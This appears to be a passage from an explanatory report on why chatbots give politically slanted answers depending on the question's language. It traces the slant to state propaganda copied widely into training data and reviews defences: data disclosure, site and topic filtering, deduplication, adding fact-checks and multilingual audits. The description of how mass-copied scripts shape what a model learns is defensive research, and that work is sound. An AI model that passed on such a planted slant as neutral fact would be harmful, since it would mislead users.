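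The answers people get depend more on their language than on their country. China blocks ChatGPT, so a slant in ChatGPT's Chinese answers mostly reaches Chinese speakers elsewhere. In the experiment with Llama, the effect carried over strongly to the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Commercial models' Chinese answers were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea as well, so a slant toward one government can extend to friendly governments.

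Bilingual people can get a second opinion from the same chatbot by asking again in another language. Everyone else can get one when a chatbot searches sources in other languages. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot had once found him a Turkish-language rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, the only rebuttal that existed.

A company could close the gap by having its model translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues say this would remove a symptom but leave the underlying influence in place. It would also make everyone depend on English-language accounts and inherit their mistakes. In 2002, for example, a parent in Tel Aviv asking about peanuts would have been better off with an answer based on Hebrew sources.

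### Defences

Waight and colleagues want AI companies to disclose more about their training data. Outsiders could then search the text itself, as the researchers did with CulturaX, instead of inferring its contents from how models complete half-finished slogans. A list of websites wouldn't be enough, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies on other sites.

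The same figure is a problem for filters that block websites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose makers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also filtered out Russian text on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the official view. They believe nobody had tried this before. They haven't measured whether it made the model less biased, and they acknowledge that the model may have lost some knowledge of Russian society, for example from forums. Filtering by subject also awkwardly resembles China's own rules for training text, because in both cases somebody decides which political writing a model may learn from.

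Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation out of its training data and blacklists untrustworthy sites when its chatbot searches the web. The chatbot still repeated 38% of the pro-China claims across the two languages, which was among the worst results, though it might have repeated more without the filters.

Giving repeated text less weight would avoid some of these choices. CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicates, but copies of the scripts survived, presumably because every website surrounds them with different menus and adverts. A company could search for shared sequences, as Waight and colleagues did, and count each script once. If a share s of the pages about a leader came from scripts, and each script appeared on c pages, the share would fall to

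(s/c) / (1 − s + s/c)

If 24% of the text is scripted and each script appears ten times, keeping one copy of each reduces the scripted share to about 3%. This method treats Beijing and a press agency alike because it penalises copying, whatever the opinion. It can't restore the criticism that censors prevented people from writing. The Llama experiment could test the method at low cost by training one version on every copy and another on one copy of each script.

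Adding reliable text may work better than removing false text. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models handle false stories much better once their training data includes fact-checking articles. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in coverage before propagandists do, and warn users where reliable sources are scarce.

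A government that commissions its own AI model has no guarantee that the model will resist foreign propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models built on the same Google model, asking about ten Russian wartime narratives in three languages. One adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, and one adapted for Russian users rejected them most firmly. Ten narratives are too few to establish a general rule.

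Regular audits in several languages are cheap, and companies respond to them. After NPR shared its results, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the questions it had failed, and Google updated some of its answers. Those fixes cover the questions the auditors asked. To find out whether an audit also improves answers to other questions, the auditors would have to keep half their questions secret and ask them again a few months later.
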